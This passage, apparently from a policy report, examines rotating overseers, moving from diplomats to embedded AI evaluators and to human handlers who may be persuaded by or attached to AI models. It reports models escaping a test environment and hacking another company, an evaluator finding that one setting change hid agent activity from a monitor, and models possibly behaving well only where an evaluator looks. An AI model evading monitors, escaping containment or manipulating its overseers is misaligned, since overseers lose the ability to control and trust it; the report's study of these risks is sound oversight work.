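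Davis told Kissinger in November 1974 that the "program of transfers out of area" was broadening the service's outlook. He offered no evidence of this improvement, and Kissinger had wanted it. Some officers still resisted leaving familiar surroundings, and the department's regional bureaus were only gradually becoming willing to accept outsiders. Davis also proposed measures that would sacrifice less regional knowledge, including training on cases in which local priorities might sway an officer's judgment, and temporary work in other federal agencies or in state and local government.

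The best-known account of the harm GLOP did is a column in The Foreign Service Journal (2006). The columnist blames the program for destroying much of the department's knowledge of the Middle East, because many "Arabists" left for better-paid work instead of spending a couple of tours elsewhere. He or she remarks that others might call localitis "expertise." The columnist was recalling these events three decades later to argue against a new round of reforms, and doesn't say how many people left. But the claim is plausible, because regional specialists had skills other employers wanted. Those who stayed would have had to rebuild their contacts after several years away.

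Canada's foreign ministry has preferred all-rounders to specialists since the 1920s, according to CIPS's *Competitive Expertise and Future Diplomacy*, a 2022 report on seven countries' diplomatic services. In a 1973 survey of Canadian diplomats, only six considered themselves specialists on the Middle East or Africa, and 16 on Asia. A royal commission had recommended slower rotation a decade earlier. Slower rotation alone might not have produced many more specialists, because the shortage also reflects Canada's promotion system, which often treats specialization as incompatible with senior leadership. Most of the ministries in the report still rotate a core of generalists, but many now encourage deeper expertise.

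### What happens when an ambassador leaves

To measure another drawback of rotation, Malis estimated how a change of ambassador affects relations with the host country. The study covers countries that had normal diplomatic relations with the United States from 1960 onward. It includes 6,279 country-years of data on military disputes, up to 2010, and 6,768 on American exports, up to 2014.

Simply comparing years with and without a change would be misleading. A government may recall its ambassador because a conflict is coming, or keep one in place for the same reason. Malis avoided this problem by using the three-year norm. An ambassador who arrived in 2001 was likely to leave in 2004, whatever was happening in 2004. The estimate has two steps:

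change of ambassador = γ × arrival three years earlier + controls + error

outcome = β × predicted change of ambassador + controls + error

The first step isolates changes that follow from the schedule, and β is the effect of those changes. In the export data, an ambassador's arrival three years earlier made a change of ambassador 26 percentage points more likely and reduced American exports to the host country by about 2.6 percent. If the arrival affected exports only by making a change more likely, the change itself reduced them by about 10 percent (2.6/0.26).

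| Effect of a change of ambassador | Simple comparison with controls | Using the three-year schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a military dispute that year | +0.9 points | +2.2 points |
| US exports to the country | −2.3% | −10% |

The estimated effect on disputes is large, given that they began in only 1.4 percent of country-years, but the usual margin of error ranges from almost zero to about 4.4 percentage points. Disputes are also defined broadly, to include any threat, display or use of force short of war.

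In one case, a 1994 dispute over salmon fishing, Canada threatened to obstruct American ships, and the US ambassador, James Blanchard, persuaded the White House to cap the American catch. Blanchard left in the spring of 1996, and the post stayed vacant into the following year. In May 1997 Canada's coast guard began seizing American fishing boats. Of four such disputes between the two countries from 1979 to 1997, three coincided with a change of ambassador.

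Exports and disputes showed no similar effect in the year before an ambassador's scheduled departure or the year after. This supports the view that the change caused the harm and suggests the harm was temporary. If exports recover fully, losing 10 percent once every three years averages about 3 percent a year, and five-year terms would lower that to 2 percent.

Malis attributes the damage to a loss of influence. A departing ambassador cannot promise to return favors, an acting one hesitates to make controversial decisions, and a new one has to learn the job. A later paper, *Status and Influence in the Foreign Policy Bureaucracy* (Malis, 2023), reports that acting officials sent fewer sensitive cables and had less access to the president. The experience of an embassy's other staff also seems to matter. Malis and Thrall (2025) found that embassies whose officers had stronger career histories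 signed more agreements with their host countries when presidents were seeking re-election.

These figures do not transfer easily to overseers. The typical gap between American ambassadors is about 100 days, and researchers cannot use the three-year schedule to separate the harm caused by the empty post from the harm caused by the newcomer. An audit partner usually has a successor ready. A foreign ministry could also avoid part of the harm by having the next ambassador ready to start at once, though American ambassadors first need the Senate's approval.

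### Whether rotation reduces clientitis

There is very little evidence on whether rotation reduces clientitis. Malis measured the disruption caused by a change of ambassador, not whether the new ambassador judges the host country more objectively. Researchers mostly assume that diplomats lean toward their hosts. Malis and Thrall, for example, assume that diplomats abroad want cooperation with the host country more than other officials do. The assumption is reasonable, since many diplomats and officials have described this preference, but it does not imply that the preference grows with time at a post.

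Whether a diplomat's preference for cooperation grows over time matters because the preference could have several sources, according to Malis, and rotation would affect them differently. If years of contact create the preference, replacing the diplomat should help. But people who value cooperation may be more likely to become diplomats, in which case the successor will probably value it too. The preference may also come from the job. An ambassador is responsible for relations with one country, so any ambassador has a reason to put those relations first, and a replacement would make the same case for the host country.

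The case of Lucius Battle suggests that the job alone can be enough to make an ambassador argue for cooperation with the host country. Battle arrived in Egypt as US ambassador in late September 1964, having never served in the region. By November 11 he was urging Washington to signal that cooperation would continue, when many in Congress wanted to use food aid to pressure President Nasser. He had not yet had a substantive meeting with Nasser, so personal friendship cannot explain his position, though it may simply have been good advice. The following month Egypt's air force shot down an American oil company's plane, which Malis attributes partly to the months without an effective ambassador.

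Researchers could test the effect of tenure by comparing embassies' forecasts in declassified cables with what happened later, such as whether a government kept a promise or survived a crisis. Rotation would probably be helping if forecasts became too favorable to the host over an ambassador's term and then became more accurate when a successor arrived, but not if they were equally favorable throughout. Hertzberg and colleagues applied a similar test to the Argentine loan officers' ratings, though forecasts of political events are harder to score than forecasts of default.

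### The uses of a sympathetic diplomat

Some sympathy for the host country may even make a diplomat more useful. Lindsey argues in *Delegated Diplomacy* (2023) that diplomats can often be believed when their leaders cannot. According to Spokojny's summary in *Review Essay 516* (2023), Lindsey's model implies that a leader should always choose a diplomat who leans somewhat toward the host.

For example, suppose two countries claim the same fishing ground, and an ambassador warns the host government that the home government will send warships unless the host gives way. A perfectly loyal ambassador would say this even if it were a bluff, so the host learns nothing from the warning. An ambassador who cares about the host would not frighten it into a needless concession, so the host believes the warning and both countries avoid a clash. But the home government can then no longer bluff through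 its ambassador. An ambassador with too much sympathy might also reveal how far the home government was willing to compromise. One political scientist who praised the book therefore describes the ideal as a "Goldilocks" level of sympathy.

The same trust encourages the host to share information. During the First World War, British officials confided in Walter Hines Page, the openly pro-British American ambassador in London, and trusted him more than they trusted the president. In Berlin, Ambassador James Gerard repeated Washington's positions and had little influence. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review* recommends such comparisons of ambassadors who served the same country at the same time. But relations with Germany might have collapsed under any ambassador. Lindsey's statistics show that leaders tend to choose diplomats who sympathize with the host country,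 but Spokojny notes that the statistics cannot show whether those diplomats do better.

Ambassadors can also be credible for reasons other than sympathy for the host. Goldfien's *Just Patronage?* argues that ambassadors from outside the diplomatic service can be credible because they know their political superiors well. A host government may care more about whether an ambassador can deliver what they promise than about whether the ambassador likes it.

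Malis's argument, unlike Lindsey's, concerns what the ambassador does at home. Other officials pursue narrower goals, and the ambassador is often the only one who speaks for the relationship as a whole. Blanchard's cap on the salmon catch cost American fishermen money but helped prevent a confrontation. American companies also exported less when an ambassador left, which counts against the idea that ambassadors generally serve the host at their own country's expense. But trade usually benefits both sides, so this finding doesn't rule out clientitis on other issues.

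### Sympathy in an overseer

Part of this argument also applies to overseers because, as Reiss argued, closeness can improve both information and compliance. But most overseers depend less on trust than diplomats do. A host government can refuse to tell an ambassador anything, whereas a bank has to show examiners its books. The more an overseer can demand by law, the less it can gain from sympathy. When an overseer depends on the overseen party for information, trust is more valuable, but that party can also more easily mislead a friendly overseer.

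The two jobs also differ in purpose. In Lindsey's model, diplomats are useful only for communication, and intelligence agencies do the reporting. Spokojny objects that diplomats do a great deal of reporting, which might require someone fully aligned with the home government. An overseer's main task is to report and judge, so the case for a sympathetic diplomat does not extend to overseers. British officials confided in Page because they expected discretion, whereas an inspector fails the public by promising discretion about a safety fault.

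Closeness to a host government can distort even a successful diplomat's reporting. President Kennedy trusted David Ormsby-Gore, the British ambassador in Washington during the Cuban missile crisis, like a member of the cabinet. According to Spokojny's account of the book, this closeness led Ormsby-Gore to keep important facts from London time and again in order to help the American side. Britain may have gained influence from the friendship, but a bank supervisor whose examiner behaved this way would miss information it employs the examiner to report.

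Sympathy is most useful in helping an overseer learn things that no law requires anyone to disclose, such as an engineer's private doubts about a pump. An agency could have one person build trust with the engineer and another, with no ties to the plant, decide on penalties. That would keep sympathy from influencing the penalty, but the engineer might stop talking after something said in confidence first led to a fine.

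## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

An AI company that lets outside evaluators work in its offices has mostly chosen to do so, whereas a bank must open its books to examiners. The evaluators therefore depend on the company's goodwill. The arrangement is also very new. Until 2026, outside evaluators usually tested a model over the internet shortly before its release. An embedded evaluator has employee-like access and can study unfinished models, internal records and how staff make decisions.

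METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, carried out the first trial in March 2026 at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks trying to evade the system that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision). The employee found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July, models at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. METR and a second research group then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators employee-like access.

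### The agreements of late 2026

A METR team now has that access at Anthropic and will publish its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in the company's offices and use its equipment.

In November, OpenAI announced narrower agreements with four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares two of these agreements, with Apollo Research and Transluce, to METR's arrangement at Anthropic. Apollo Research tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, and Transluce is a nonprofit research lab.

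| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Employee-like | Limited to agreed subjects, with conversations mainly with approved employees | A handful of models, selected tests and records |
| Publication | No company veto | Two reports | One report, with nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |
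| What the company may redact | Certain sensitive findings | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other nonpublic information |

OpenAI also plans two assessments by METR, one of them on misbehavior in its largest training run of a particular kind. The fourth organization, Goodfire, will analyze the inner workings of OpenAI's models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) says this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire may well make the models safer, but its role is closer to a consultant's than an overseer's.

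Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not "employee-like." One critic, Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

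The agreements also differ on money. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. Anthropic thinks evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially, but it is paying the consulting company Accenture to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI, which gives it another reason to stay on good terms with AI companies.

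### Rules on tenure

OpenAI's pilots have end dates, but this isn't mandatory rotation, because OpenAI can decide whether an evaluator comes back. Transluce expects to return in early 2027 for a larger assessment whose details are still undecided, so it will write its first report while its return still depends on OpenAI. Italian audit firms were more cautious in their final three-year term, when they could not be renewed.

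Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "ongoing access" rather than access for a fixed term. But he promised it to a team, so METR could still change the team's members.

OpenAI's protocols include a part on "conflict disclosures & cool off periods." In proposals for AI oversight, a cooling-off period is usually the time an evaluator must wait before taking a job at an AI company, not before returning to the same assignment.

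Anthropic and other AI companies have also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's description of the pledge includes no limit on how long an auditor may stay. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents its pilots as a way to meet its commitments under the accord. A company may therefore be able to keep the pledge without giving anyone employee-like access.

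Legal requirements have so far focused on whether companies use an outside evaluator at all. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire a third party to audit their compliance every year. The passages Charnock and colleagues quote from the two documents set no limit on how many years the same evaluator may serve.

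Researchers have discussed rotation but rarely made it a priority. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) proposed an oversight board for AI audits that could decide whether to require rotation. Charnock and colleagues list it among the possible terms of an agreement but leave it out of their main recommendations, which call for evaluators to disclose and manage conflicts of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction. More than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). None of its five conditions sets a maximum stay or a cooling-off period.

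The omission is understandable, since hardly anyone has yet stayed long enough for the question to arise. Evaluators are also asking for more continuity. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) calls for "persistent, deep access."

### Which routes to capture rotation would reach

The most serious route to capture is the evaluator's dependence on the company for access. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the material METR used to review an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated AI research: passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. All of it came from Anthropic. An evaluator that will need the same cooperation next time has a reason to word its criticism gently. Replacing the evaluator's staff would not remove that reason, and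 newcomers would have to ask the company even more questions.

Rotation could also give the company more influence over who assesses it. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who works on site. It can screen them for legitimate concerns about security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, but each rotation would give it another chance to reject someone. Transluce has promised to publish which requests for access OpenAI declines. If evaluators also published how many of their staff a company had rejected, the company would find it harder to misuse this power.

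The prospect of a later job can also capture assessors, because their skills are valuable to the companies they assess. A company can hire a whole organization by buying it. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Rotation doesn't address the temptation of a later job and may increase it, since people whose posts end on a known date have to think about where they will work next.

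A ban on later employment is the more direct remedy. US law makes some senior bank examiners wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar waits before an evaluator joins the company they assessed or one of its competitors, but warn that this would make recruitment harder. They also think excluding everyone with past ties to an AI company would be impractical because so few people have the necessary expertise.

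Evaluators also have friends at AI companies, and many of these friendships began outside the assessments. METR has disclosed that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies." It has worked from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes this disclosure and argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Rotation would limit friendships that form in Anthropic's offices but would leave these older ties in place, as with the oil inspectors in Louisiana. If an assessor lives with one of the company's engineers, METR should send someone else from the start rather than wait two years to rotate the assessor out.

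A shared outlook may be the hardest of these influences to see. Evaluators and the safety staff at AI companies belong to the same small field, and some have worked together. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that the pilot builds on earlier work with OpenAI, including tests of training meant to stop models from scheming against their developers. This experience makes Apollo better qualified, but it could also make it slower to question methods it has already examined and found useful. Moving evaluators from one AI company to another would do little about assumptions that both companies share. People from other fields, such as nuclear safety, might question more of those assumptions, but they would need much longer to learn how the models work.

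So rotation would mainly limit friendships formed on the job and provide a fresh look. Gyges concludes that METR cannot be a meaningful check at all, partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. A report METR published in early November is some evidence to the contrary. It covered how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models, and NPR describes the concern it caused in the field. But the METR team had been in place for only about three weeks, so the report can't show how the team will judge Anthropic after several years.

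### An invented staffing example

Rotation also requires enough qualified people. Suppose that five companies each host six assessors, for a total of 30 posts. If every post is always filled, then

people needed = posts × (years in post + years away) / years in post.

"Years away" means time away from embedded posts at all five companies. With two-year terms and two years away, 30 people are serving at any time and another 30 are waiting, so the field needs 60. The table shows how the number changes under other rules.

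| Years in post | Years away | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | None, with a direct move to a rival company | 30 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 38 |
| 2 | 2 | 60 |
| 4 | 2 | 45 |

If assessors can move directly to a rival company, rotation doesn't increase the number of people the field needs. Someone who worked at all five companies in turn would not return to the first for eight years, long enough for friendships to fade.

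Rotating assessors between companies puts confidential information at risk. An assessor can leave a laptop and notes behind but will still remember how one company's engineers solved a problem that the next company is working on. Charnock and colleagues call this tacit knowledge. METR already faces this risk as an organization because it is due to assess both OpenAI and Anthropic. It could reduce the risk by keeping its two teams separate, but moving people directly from one to the other would undo that separation.

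Evaluators also have to keep what they know secure from outsiders. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive.

A six-month gap may be a reasonable compromise. AI companies change their models and internal systems so often that many technical details would be out of date by then, though knowledge of a long-term research plan might not be. In the example, a six-month gap would require eight extra people, compared with 30 for a two-year gap.

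The people waiting could work at their own organization and review what their colleagues inside the companies have found. Charnock and colleagues suggest this kind of review for evaluators that have too few staff to rotate. The constraint would then be the number of people willing to stay in the field. In the example with 60 people, 15 finish a term each year. If a third of them took other jobs instead of returning, the field would have to train five new assessors a year to keep its numbers steady.

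Rotating outside evaluators may be difficult at present, because METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI have only 12 members between them. Money may be less of an obstacle, since METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

### How much knowledge a move would destroy

In METR's first trial, the employee learned enough about Anthropic's systems within three weeks to find a flaw that METR called "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of them. Changing a single setting could disguise an AI agent's activity so that the monitoring system ignored it. The flaw shows that party-specific knowledge matters, but a resident inspector needs far longer than three weeks to learn a nuclear plant. One trial with a narrow subject is weak evidence, and an assessor who had to judge the whole company would need longer.

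Evaluators' knowledge of an AI company's systems also goes out of date faster than inspectors' knowledge of a nuclear plant. A company may replace its monitoring system within months, and an evaluator who knew every fault in the old one then has less of an advantage over a newcomer, so rotation sacrifices less expertise. Knowledge of people, such as which manager tends to promise fixes that never arrive, stays useful longer.

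If a newcomer needs three months to become fully useful, learning takes up about 12 percent of a two-year term and about 6 percent of a four-year term. These figures are also invented, but they suggest that terms of several years would be workable, while pilots of six weeks or four months leave little time for work after the learning is done. The OpenAI investigation took six days instead of the planned two because the evaluators needed to clarify questions and fill gaps in earlier drafts.

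### Moving people or replacing the evaluator

An evaluation organization that rotates its own staff keeps its contract, its files and much of its knowledge of the company. It also still has an incentive to be invited back. As in an audit firm, a new assessor may hesitate to embarrass a colleague by exposing a mistake, especially in a small organization where everyone knows each other.

Replacing METR with another organization would remove both problems, but there are few others to choose from. The new evaluator would also have to negotiate access and learn the company's systems, which could cause delays in an emergency. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators already in place can investigate an incident faster because they know the systems and have the legal agreements they need.

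The benefit of replacing an evaluator would also depend on who picks the successor. If the company chose, it could replace a strict evaluator with an easier one and present the change as good practice. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for favorable auditors. *Outsider Oversight* suggests that a regulator or accreditation body could choose the auditor, or that a central fund could pay. Without such measures, mandatory replacement could leave the field with evaluators who all hope to be chosen next.

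For now, rotating individuals within an evaluator is the more practical option. Staggered terms would keep the team from losing all its knowledge of the company at once. If six assessors served two years each and one left every four months, five would remain at every handover, although the newest would have only four months' experience there. A newcomer might still absorb the team's assumptions, as a new audit partner may do when shadowing the old one.

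### A second reviewer and the right to publish

A second outside reviewer could provide a fresh look without ending anyone's assignment. OpenAI's four assessors provide this only in part, because each has a different subject. METR and Apollo will both study how training affects a model's behavior, so they may be able to check some of each other's conclusions. On other subjects, an assessor who overlooks a problem can expect that nobody else will examine the same evidence soon.

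The successor check has the same weakness. It requires someone to compare two assessments of the same facts, as the Argentine bank could. An evaluator's evidence mostly stays on the company's computers, and Charnock and colleagues mention that agreements may include rules for deleting evaluators' notes. If the company deletes the notes, a successor cannot tell whether the predecessor missed a problem or saw it and kept quiet. The company could instead store the notes securely on its premises, where a successor or second reviewer could read them without taking a copy.

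Publication can put similar pressure on assessors, since any expert who reads the evidence can question the conclusion. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators may publish, out of concern for trade secrets. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before a report appears. A short delay is reasonable when a report would otherwise show attackers how to exploit a weakness.

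Apollo may publish what it learns in conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This keeps rumors out of the reports, but it also lets OpenAI block a true account that only an employee could give. Apollo can still disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions. Transluce can likewise state publicly when redactions have significantly affected its conclusions.

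Publication helps least with models that OpenAI uses only internally, because Transluce may not publish its results on them. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can put pressure on management but belongs to the same organization. A second evaluator with access to the same models would be most useful in these cases, since outside experts have no other way to check Transluce's work.

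The right to publish and a second reviewer's access to the evidence would start to work sooner than a time limit. Both can affect the METR team's first report. The team started at Anthropic in October 2026, so a two-year limit would not move anyone until October 2028.

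## People who work directly with an AI system

An AI system could also capture the people who test or direct it, even without aiming to. These include evaluators and handlers, whose job is to converse with or direct a particular system over a long time. An evaluator who resists pressure from an AI company could still trust the company's model too much.

The best-known case is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tested a chatbot called LaMDA for biased language. In 2022 he announced that LaMDA was sentient and published conversations with it, and Google dismissed him that July. He had been talking to LaMDA for months, but it is unclear whether the length of contact influenced his belief. If it did, limiting how long anyone works with one model might have helped. If a few conversations were enough to convince him, a limit would mostly replace experienced people with newcomers who are just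 as easily influenced.

### Who has proposed a limit

The clearest published proposal comes from Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. People who must approve one step after another stop reading what they approve, and people who rarely need to intervene lose the skill to do so. Among other remedies, they suggest that employers rotate staff between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI. Employers could also plant known errors, called canaries, in an agent's output and give anyone who misses them a break, a new assignment or more training. They don't specify how long an assignment should last, and they report no test of rotation.

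Its main concern is fatigue and overreliance rather than capture. A tired reviewer overlooks faults without favoring the system, much like the Florida inspectors who paid less attention on a second visit. Moving such a reviewer to another AI system would do little good, because the reviewer would have just as much to approve. A few weeks of work without AI would probably help more.

Some online essays make arguments that bear more directly on capture. *Take precautionary measures against superhuman AI persuasion* claims that the more time people spend with a skilled talker, the more influence that person gains over them. Its example is a couple who had vowed not to buy a timeshare but bought one after a few hours with a salesman. Since a stranger succeeded that quickly, the example is a poor argument for a limit of months on an overseer's term.

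*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a slower process in which a politician ignores an AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, suffers for the mistake, and learns to listen next time. After many good recommendations, a single false one attracts no suspicion. This kind of trust is hard to guard against because it is reasonable. Rotation may not remove it, since a newcomer will hear from colleagues how often the system has been right.

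The forum writer abramdemski, in *abramdemski's shortform*, worries that employees of AI companies could become attached to a model and try to copy it out of the company, and asks how many hours of chatting a day would be a "safe dose." One reply rejects the dose comparison and argues that chatbots attract people by meeting a need that is otherwise unmet in their lives. If that is right, who works with the model matters more than how long they are assigned to it.

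### Attachment that builds over weeks

Several trials have followed people who used a chatbot regularly. In an MIT and OpenAI study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers recruited participants online and paid them $100, according to a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

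People who used the chatbot more each day ended the month more emotionally dependent on it. On a scale from 1 to 5 that measures distress at separation and the feeling of needing the chatbot, the regression coefficient was 0.10 after adjustment for initial dependence. But participants chose how long to talk, so attachment may have caused the longer use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

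*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence because the researchers controlled how friendly the AI was. They adjusted a model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that acted eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults one version to talk with for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

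Participants' sadness when conversations ended rose by 1.9 points a week on a 100-point scale. Most of the rise came in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. Sadness averaged 6 points higher with the friendly versions than with the cold ones. Yet over the same month participants felt less understood, and the friendly versions' lead in how engaging people found them shrank from 11 points to 4. About 23 percent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. An employer therefore can't rule out attachment by asking handlers how much they enjoy working with a model.

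The study also bears on Lemoine's case, because an evaluator who believes that a model can suffer has a reason to protect it. After a month, belief that AI is really conscious was 4.9 points higher among people who had talked to a friendly version than among those who had talked to a cold one. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the difference was 0.9 points and not statistically significant.

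Participants found the cold versions just as helpful as the friendly ones, so a company could give its handlers a colder version with little loss of helpfulness. Evaluators would still have to test the version that the public uses.

Attachment can also start within days. In *Tailored to you*, a 2026 Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 992 people asked an AI for advice about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Their sense of closeness to the AI grew by 0.15 points per session, an effect size of 0.19, and they became more willing to take its advice. If closeness keeps growing at anything like that rate, it will be well established long before a one-year limit takes effect.

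None of these trials tested whether people attached to an AI system judge it less accurately, so they show a possible cause of capture but not capture itself.

### Slow persuasion

The best test of whether an AI can gradually change people's opinions found little effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fit the conversation. This moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect was growing.

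Part of the reason is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the group never encountered it. For an evaluator, the subject is the model's own behavior, which comes up every day. But more exposure didn't seem to make the chatbot much more persuasive. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings to discuss basic income heard more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, yet their views moved no further.

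Together, the long trials give fairly good evidence that people's feelings toward an AI grow with exposure, but little evidence that its influence on their opinions also grows.

### Persuasion in a single conversation

At the end of the eight weeks, Velez and colleagues had a different group hold one conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view. That conversation shifted their views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as eight weeks of quiet persuasion.

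Other experiments confirm how quickly AI can persuade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues analyzed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first two of their four studies, AI moved people's views on British political issues by 13.9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 people chose among five books, and the share who picked a sponsored one ranged from 22 to 61 percent depending on the condition. Random choice would have given 20 percent.

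The advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues measured seems to come from how much information AI can supply. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages as short and slow as the debaters' own, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Whether people thought a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were wrong. A company could apply similar limits to its handlers' conversations with the AI. This would help from the first day, although even the limited AI was as persuasive as an expert.

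Much of the effect fades over time. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier paper by Hackenburg and other co-authors, between 36 and 42 percent of it remained after a month. In the 2026 study, it fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people surveyed again five to ten months later. These figures suggest that a handler who needs a cooling-off period should stay away for several months. They are less informative about someone still at work, who has another conversation every day.

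The subjects in all these experiments were members of the public, not trained evaluators, who know more about AI and may expect manipulation. The experiments also used AI systems instructed to persuade, while a model under evaluation normally has no such instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues mention AI auditors as possible targets but did not test any.

The closest workplace evidence is a warning from Steven Randazzo, a visiting researcher at Harvard, reported by MIT Sloan. Randazzo says people who review AI output are vulnerable to "persuasion bombing," in which the AI argues for its answer with growing intensity. Yet companies often assume that a human reviewer removes the risk of relying on AI.

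Experience may offer some protection. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, describes a study in which people paired with an AI persuader became progressively less persuaded. If evaluators respond the same way, rotation would replace people who have built up some resistance with people who have none.

### When the damage comes early

The invented example of skill and willingness shows why the speed of influence matters. In the original version, willingness fell gradually, which made five years the best term. The table adds a case in which willingness drops within days to 0.66, its sixth-year level in the original, and stays there, while skill grows as before.

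| Length of term | Average quality if willingness falls over six years | Average quality if it falls to 0.66 within days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| 2 years | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| 3 years | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| 4 years | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 5 years | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| 6 years | 0.64 | 0.51 |

When the damage happens early, rotation has only drawbacks. Each newcomer loses willingness almost immediately and must also learn the job, so five-year terms average 0.49 and one-year terms 0.33. Measures that act before or during a conversation, such as careful selection of handlers or a second reader, would help more.

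People may learn a model's habits in months rather than years. If both skill and willingness changed twelve times as fast as in the original example, the best term would be five months. The attachment trials fit a gradual decline better than the persuasion experiments do. A term limit may therefore suit a handler who chats with one model all day better than an evaluator who runs structured tests.

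### The same model for every newcomer

Rotation makes a banker start over with each new examiner, but an AI model can treat every new overseer the same way. If its manner or arguments sway most people, they will probably sway the replacement too.

People differ in how vulnerable they are, and rotation would shorten the time a vulnerable person spends in the post. It would also expose more people to the model. Suppose 5 percent of handlers would fall under a model's influence almost at once. With one handler for five years, the chance of influence is 5 percent. With a new handler each year, the chance that at least one of the five is influenced is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. Each influenced handler would serve only a fifth as long, so the expected share of time under influence would still be 5 percent.

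Whether rotation helps depends on the kind of harm. If an influenced handler writes slightly generous reports, the damage grows with time and rotation makes no difference on average. If one influenced person could copy the model out of the company, as abramdemski fears, a single lapse might be enough, and rotation would raise the risk. A company could reduce that danger by denying handlers access to the model's files.

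### Clearing the model's memory

Many AI systems store information from earlier conversations. Deleting it amounts to rotating the system instead of the handler, because the system no longer has any record of the handler. A bank could not erase its managers' memories in this way.

A commenter on *Take precautionary measures against superhuman AI persuasion* doubted that a system without memory could pursue a long campaign of influence. Clearing memory would also make it harder for a model to learn one evaluator's habits and behave well only where that evaluator usually looks. A plant's managers can learn a returning inspector's habits in the same way.

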